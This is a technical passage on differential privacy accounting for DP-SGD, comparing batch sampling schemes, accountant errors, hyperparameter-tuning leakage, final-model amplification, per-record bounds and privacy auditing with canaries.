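For example, let C = 1, and suppose that every record has a gradient of −1 except Alice's, which is +1. In a shuffled run with batches of size b, the gradients in every batch without her record sum to −b before noise. Those in the batch with her record sum to −b + 2 on D and −b + 1 on D′, where her record is blank. The attacker checks whether any noisy sum is more than 4.25 above −b. This happens with probability 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ on D and 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹ on D′. Subtracting δ from the first probability and dividing by the second gives about 60,000, so ε must be at least ln 60,000 ≈ 11.

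Under Poisson sampling, a blank record doesn't take anyone's place, so D′ has no unusual batch. Alice's record raises a sum by only 1, and the attacker must look for sums more than 3.25 above their expected values. With 10,000 batches, noise alone produces such a sum with probability 4 × 10⁻⁷, and her record raises this to 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. The same calculation gives an ε of only 1.9.

*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) proves new lower bounds on ε for shuffling over several epochs and again finds large gaps between shuffling and Poisson sampling. It also shows how to draw Poisson batches from very large datasets by parallel computation, so engineers can train with the sampling that the privacy accounting assumes.

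### Errors about adjacency and worst-case pairs

Drawing a new fixed-size batch at every step causes a similar error. With plenty of noise, the true ε is about twice the one computed for Poisson batches, as in the earlier comparison for added or removed records. With little noise, the error is far larger. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) shows this for 10,000 steps with q = 0.001 and σ = 0.8.

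| δ | ε, Poisson batches | ε, fixed-size batches |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.19 | 17.48 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.96 | 15.26 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 12.98 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.64 | 10.62 |

Fixed-size batches at σ = 0.8 are equivalent to Poisson batches at σ = 0.4, where sampling no longer hides a record well. Raising δ a thousandfold does not close the gap.

Lebeda and colleagues also found an error in some numerical accountants, which identify the worst-case pair of datasets for one step and treat it as the worst case over many steps. A form of randomised response is a counterexample. The mechanism outputs 1 if its batch contains a 1 and 0 otherwise, but flips the answer with probability 1/4. D contains only zeros, D′ has an additional 1, and each record enters the batch with probability 1/2. On D, the mechanism outputs 0 with probability 3/4. On D′, it outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability.

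For one step, the comparison from D′ to D requires the larger δ at every positive ε. For two steps, the answer depends on ε:

| ε | δ required from D to D′ | δ required from D′ to D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.229 | 0.167 |
| 0.69 | 0.063 | 0.125 |

An accountant that checked only the direction from D′ to D would report a δ of 0.167 at ε = 0.29, which is too small. Google's library avoids this error by computing both directions and keeping the larger δ. For Gaussian noise, Lebeda and colleagues searched many settings, found no counterexample, and conjecture that none exists.

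When adjacent datasets D and D′ differ by a replaced record, checking both directions, D against D′ and D′ against D, may not be enough. The record in D can have the larger value at one step and the record in D′ can have it at the next, so the worst case can mix the two directions. Lebeda and colleagues show this for sampled Laplace noise. They also correct the claim in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* that Poisson and fixed-size batches have identical privacy curves under replacement.

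### Sampling schemes that are easier to run

*Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) proposed assigning each record independently to one random batch per epoch, as a more practical alternative to Poisson sampling. Each record still appears once per epoch, as in shuffling, but the other records' batches reveal nothing about which batch it is in. At the same noise level, models were about as accurate as with shuffling, and in practical settings privacy was similar to or better than with Poisson sampling.

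A generalisation, called random allocation or balanced iteration subsampling, assigns each record to exactly k of the T steps, chosen at random. In *Less Random, More Private*, Dong and Özgür (2026) prove that this scheme is the best of its class when the noise is very small and when it is very large. The class contains all schemes in which each record's steps are chosen independently of other records' steps and records take part equally often on average.

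When noise is small, their argument starts from the privacy loss of a record that took part in m steps, whose largest term is m/(2σ²). Under Poisson sampling, m varies. In the running example, it has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 10, so some records are in 130 batches and lose more privacy than average. Fixing m at k removes this variation. The choice of steps then affects only a much smaller term, and privacy is best when all combinations of k steps are equally likely. Balls-and-bins sampling allows fewer combinations because it requires one appearance per epoch, so it is slightly worse in the small-noise limit.

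Across more than 60 realistic configurations, random allocation needed up to 9.6% less noise than Poisson sampling when the noise was low, and the two schemes were equally good when it was high. Rényi accounts and numerical accounts built from single steps had not shown the low-noise advantage because their bounds for random allocation are loose. Dong and Özgür instead simulate training outputs, calculate the privacy loss of each and average the results to estimate δ. For δ = 10⁻⁵, this takes on the order of a million simulations. Because the estimate is random, a formal guarantee also needs a verification step, whose chance of error counts towards δ.

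van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, derive a formula for one epoch that needs no simulation. With σ = 1 and about 1.14 million batches, it guarantees that an attacker's detection rate exceeds the false-positive rate by at most one percentage point. The formula is cautious, since the exact figure for these settings is about 0.05 points. They also cite an impossibility result for both shuffling and random allocation: with M batches per epoch, no σ below 1/√(2 ln M) gives meaningful privacy. For 10,000 batches, this threshold is 0.23. The result is for one epoch and the worst case. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) shows that its limits for shuffling extend to Poisson sampling up to constant factors.

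### A divisor that depends on the data

DP-SGD usually divides the noisy gradient sum by the batch size, and most accounts treat this as harmless post-processing. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the division can reveal information if the divisor depends on the private data. For example, if the program divides by q times the number of records, adding one record slightly shrinks both the noise and the gradient.

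One extra record changes the standard deviation of the noise only slightly, but an attacker can measure that change across a large model's many coordinates. In the running example with a million parameters, the change is one part in 50,000. An attacker who knows the other gradients can measure the standard deviation to one part in 1,400 from a single step and to one part in 141,000 from all 10,000 steps. With all the steps, the change is 2.8 times the measurement error. The gradients themselves separate training with the record from training without it by only about 0.25 on the same scale.

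Rounding can make the leak worse. With 50,000 records and q = 0.01, the divisor is 500. Removing one record makes it 499.99, which a program that rounds down turns into 499. The noise then changes by one part in 500, which is enough to detect in a single step.

Wang, Cui and colleagues found that Opacus versions 0.14 to 1.4 divide by the expected batch size and that the 1.5 versions round it down first. They audited four published training methods, three of them built on Opacus, and measured more leakage than the usual guarantee allows. These audits used small datasets, where one record changes the divisor most. Dividing by a fixed public number easily avoids the problem, because that division is post-processing.

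### Choosing the best of many runs

Engineers usually train a private model several times, with different learning rates or clipping norms, and keep the best one. But they often report only the ε of the run that produced it.

The choice of settings can reveal private data. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, showed this with a support vector machine trained without privacy on 40 points. Its one setting controls how heavily training penalises misclassified points. Without outliers in the data, higher values made the model less accurate, but adding eight outliers moved the best value to about 8. Someone who saw only the chosen value could therefore infer whether the outliers were in the data.

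Making every run private limits this leak, but the total privacy loss can still grow in proportion to the number of runs. Suppose one run produces a bad model with probability p on D and e^(−ε)p on D′. If the engineer always trains ten models and publishes the best, the published model is bad only if all ten are. This happens with probability p¹⁰ on D and e^(−10ε)p¹⁰ on D′, so publishing a bad model has a privacy loss of 10ε.

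Papernot and Steinke avoid this by making the number of runs random and secret. The program draws a number K, trains K models with randomly chosen settings, and releases only the best one. A bad model now probably means that K was small, so it reveals much less about the data. Liu and Talwar showed in 2019 that if each run satisfies pure ε-DP, drawing K from a geometric distribution gives a total of 3ε. Papernot and Steinke reduce this to 2ε with a logarithmic distribution, however large the average number of runs.

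They also prove a Rényi version, which suits DP-SGD. For the logarithmic distribution with parameter γ, the released model satisfies

R_total(α) = R(α) + (1 − 1/β)·R(β) + ln(1/γ)/β + ln(E[K])/(α − 1),

where R is the Rényi curve of one run and β is a second order that the engineer can choose freely. The number of runs enters only through logarithms.

In the running example, an average of ten runs requires γ = 0.027. With the best β, about 10, the two middle terms total 0.65. At order 22, R(α) is 0.72 and the last term is 0.11, so R_total is 1.48. The standard conversion adds 0.55, giving an ε of 2.03. The table compares this with adding up a fixed number of runs.

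| Number of runs | ε, fixed number | ε, random number with this average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | – |
| 10 | 4.2 | 2.03 |
| 100 | 15.4 | 2.37 |

The drawback is that K, the number of models trained, may be small. When K averages ten, there is a 27% chance that the program trains only one model. Other distributions make K more predictable but increase the privacy loss. With a Poisson distribution, for example, the loss grows with the logarithm of the average number of runs. The method also requires the engineer to choose settings at random, without learning from earlier runs. Ponomareva and colleagues note that many tuning programs use earlier results to choose the next settings, and they describe private tuning as still at an early stage.

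*Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) tightened the analysis of tuning by replacing the Rényi curve with the full curve of δ against ε, which allows about three times as many candidate models for the same guarantee. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) shows that the general bound is tight for some mechanisms, but its strongest attacks on tuned DP-SGD models revealed clearly less leakage than the bound allows. The real privacy loss from tuning may therefore be smaller than these bounds, though larger than the ε of the final run.

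### Releasing only the final model

Most engineers publish only the final model, so the noise of later steps might hide what an early batch revealed.

Feldman and colleagues proved this for convex losses in 2018 and called it privacy amplification by iteration. Their argument uses a shifted Rényi divergence, which ignores differences in the parameters up to a certain distance. Consider a record that the program uses only once:

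1. Until that step, training on D and on D′ is the same. The record then moves the parameters by at most some distance s.
2. If the loss is convex and smooth and the learning rate is small enough, later gradient steps cannot move the two sets of parameters further apart.
3. Every step adds fresh noise. If it has standard deviation ν on each coordinate, it can hide a distance a at a Rényi cost of αa²/(2ν²).
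4. Divide s equally among the k remaining steps, counting the one that used the record. Each costs α(s/k)²/(2ν²), so the total is αs²/(2kν²).

A record with 100 steps remaining therefore has a hundredth of the usual bound. A record in the last batch gains nothing.

The privacy bound can level off even though training uses each record again in every epoch. Altschuler and Talwar proved this in 2022 for convex losses when the program keeps the parameters within a bounded region. At any late step, the parameters of two runs can differ by at most the width of that region, and the noise added in the remaining steps can hide the difference, so the early steps no longer add to the bound.

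Another approach models training as a particle that moves downhill on the loss surface while noise pushes it around. Chourasia, Ye and Shokri used it in 2021 to show that the Rényi divergence of full-batch training approaches a constant exponentially fast if the loss is strongly convex. Many of these proofs rely on a log-Sobolev inequality, a condition that makes the distribution of the parameters quickly lose its dependence on earlier steps. In *Rényi Differential Privacy for Heavy-Tailed SDEs via Fractional Poincaré Inequalities*, Dupuis, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues extend the approach to noise with occasional large jumps, where that inequality may fail. They use a weaker condition and also get a bound that does not grow with time, but it rises with α² instead of α.

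Neural networks do not have convex losses, so *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD*, by Liang, Zhang and colleagues, assumes only that the gradient changes smoothly with the parameters. The distance between two runs can then grow from one step to the next, but only by a limited factor. The paper proves that the bound still levels off if the program keeps the parameters in a bounded region.

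The level it reaches is too high to help with a typical neural network. Under the formula in the 2025 extended version, the noise of roughly one step has to hide the full width of the region. In the running example, this improves on the ordinary account only if the region is narrower than about a quarter of the noise that one step adds to a single parameter, and a model confined to such a small region could hardly learn anything.

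A large improvement for neural networks in general also seems unlikely, because attacks that use only the final model can come close to the standard bound in some settings. Engineers should therefore keep the standard ε unless they can check that the assumptions of one of these theorems hold.

### Records that leak less than the worst case

The computed bound covers the worst case, a record whose gradient stands out from all the others, but a typical record resembles many others. If a hundred photographs of cats produce almost the same gradient, the number of them in each batch already varies, so one more is hard to detect.

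*Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) derives a Rényi bound for a particular record in a particular dataset. The bound depends on how much the record changes the updates from different random batches at each step, and it is small if most batches produce similar updates with and without the record. The individual Rényi filter, by contrast, considers only the length of a person's own gradient.

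Thudi and colleagues add up the steps using the average leakage along likely training paths instead of the leakage at the worst possible parameters. They estimate this average by training several times. On common image datasets, many records had a much lower ε than the standard accounting gives, in some cases more than ten times lower. Records that the model classified correctly were better protected than those it misclassified.

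These results help explain why attacks fail against many records, but they can't replace the ordinary guarantee. The bound for Alice's record depends on everyone else's data, and it no longer applies if an attacker can change those data. An engineer also can't use the low values to reduce the noise for everyone, because unusual records would then lose their protection. Such records, like that of a patient with a rare disease, often need it most.

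### Measuring privacy by attack

An audit measures leakage directly by training many models, half of them with a chosen record called a canary, and then trying to tell which models were trained on it. A typical canary is an image with a wrong label. A model with a low error on that label has probably memorised the canary.

Let TPR be the auditor's detection rate and FPR the false-positive rate. *UniAud* (2025) gives the basic rule that ε is at least ln(TPR/FPR). With a positive δ, the rule becomes

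ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ)/FPR ).

The auditor can only estimate the attack's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), so the bound on ε must allow for sampling error. Suppose an attack makes no mistakes on 200 models trained with the canary and 200 trained without it. At 95% confidence for each rate, the TPR could still be as low as 98.5% and the FPR as high as 1.5%, so the auditor can conclude only that ε is at least 4.2. To show that ε is at least 10, the auditor would need about 66,000 models without the canary, even if the attack still made no mistakes.

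Many auditors try several detection thresholds on the same models without correcting for the repeated attempts, or assume that the error rates follow a Gaussian curve and extrapolate to very low false-positive rates. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, warn that both shortcuts can make the measured ε too high, so that it is no longer a proven lower bound. They use both in their main results so that the results can be compared with earlier audits.

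Modi and colleagues trained 400 models for each audit, with a computed ε of 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They tested three kinds of canary and a filter that drops suspicious training records. After every epoch, the filter removes the five records with the largest gradients in each class, which adds up to 8–10% of the data over the run.

| Canary | Dataset | Measured ε | Measured ε with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
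| Image altered to look like another class | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
| Same | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Image with a random wrong label | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Same | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Image in the direction where the data vary least | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |
| Same | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |

The highest measured value, 3.46, is about a third of the computed bound, but the true ε is not necessarily 3.46. Earlier auditors came within 30% of the computed bound when they could choose the canary's gradients directly instead of planting an image. Standard accounting allows for such an attacker, so its bound cannot be very loose against that attacker. The true ε may well be lower against someone who can only contribute an image and see the final model.

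The filter does not change the computed bound. It scores each record using only that record and the privately trained model, so removing the five highest-scoring records from each of two adjacent datasets leaves the datasets adjacent. But the measured ε falls to almost zero, while accuracy drops by about one percentage point or less. Modi and colleagues suggest that the filtered models may really be more private, or that current audits may be unable to detect what they leak. The filter removes the odd records that auditors plant, so the low measured ε is weak evidence about the privacy of less conspicuous records that stay in training.

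A good audit result can be misleading, as it was for HAMP, an earlier defence with no formal guarantee. HAMP hides how confident a model is in its predictions, which defeats attacks that rely on confidence. A later attack used only the predicted labels, and in Modi and colleagues' reproduction it identified 28.5% of the canaries at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Audits are most reliable for finding mistakes. If a valid lower bound exceeds the computed ε, the accounting does not match the program, as with the data-dependent divisor. A low bound cannot confirm that the accounting is right, because a better attack may produce a higher one.

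Training hundreds of models also takes too much compute for large systems. One-run audits instead use a single training run and include each of many canaries with probability 1/2. Under pure ε-DP, an attacker can correctly guess whether each canary was included with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). If 700 of 1,000 guesses are right, ε is probably close to 0.85 or higher, before correcting for chance.

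*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) found that simple guessing rules can understate the leakage and that stronger attacks significantly raise the lower bound on CIFAR-10. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) keep each canary's numerical score instead of reducing it to a yes or no. When the auditor can see the gradients, the sum of these scores is approximately normal, and using its distribution gives a tighter lower bound from the same training run.
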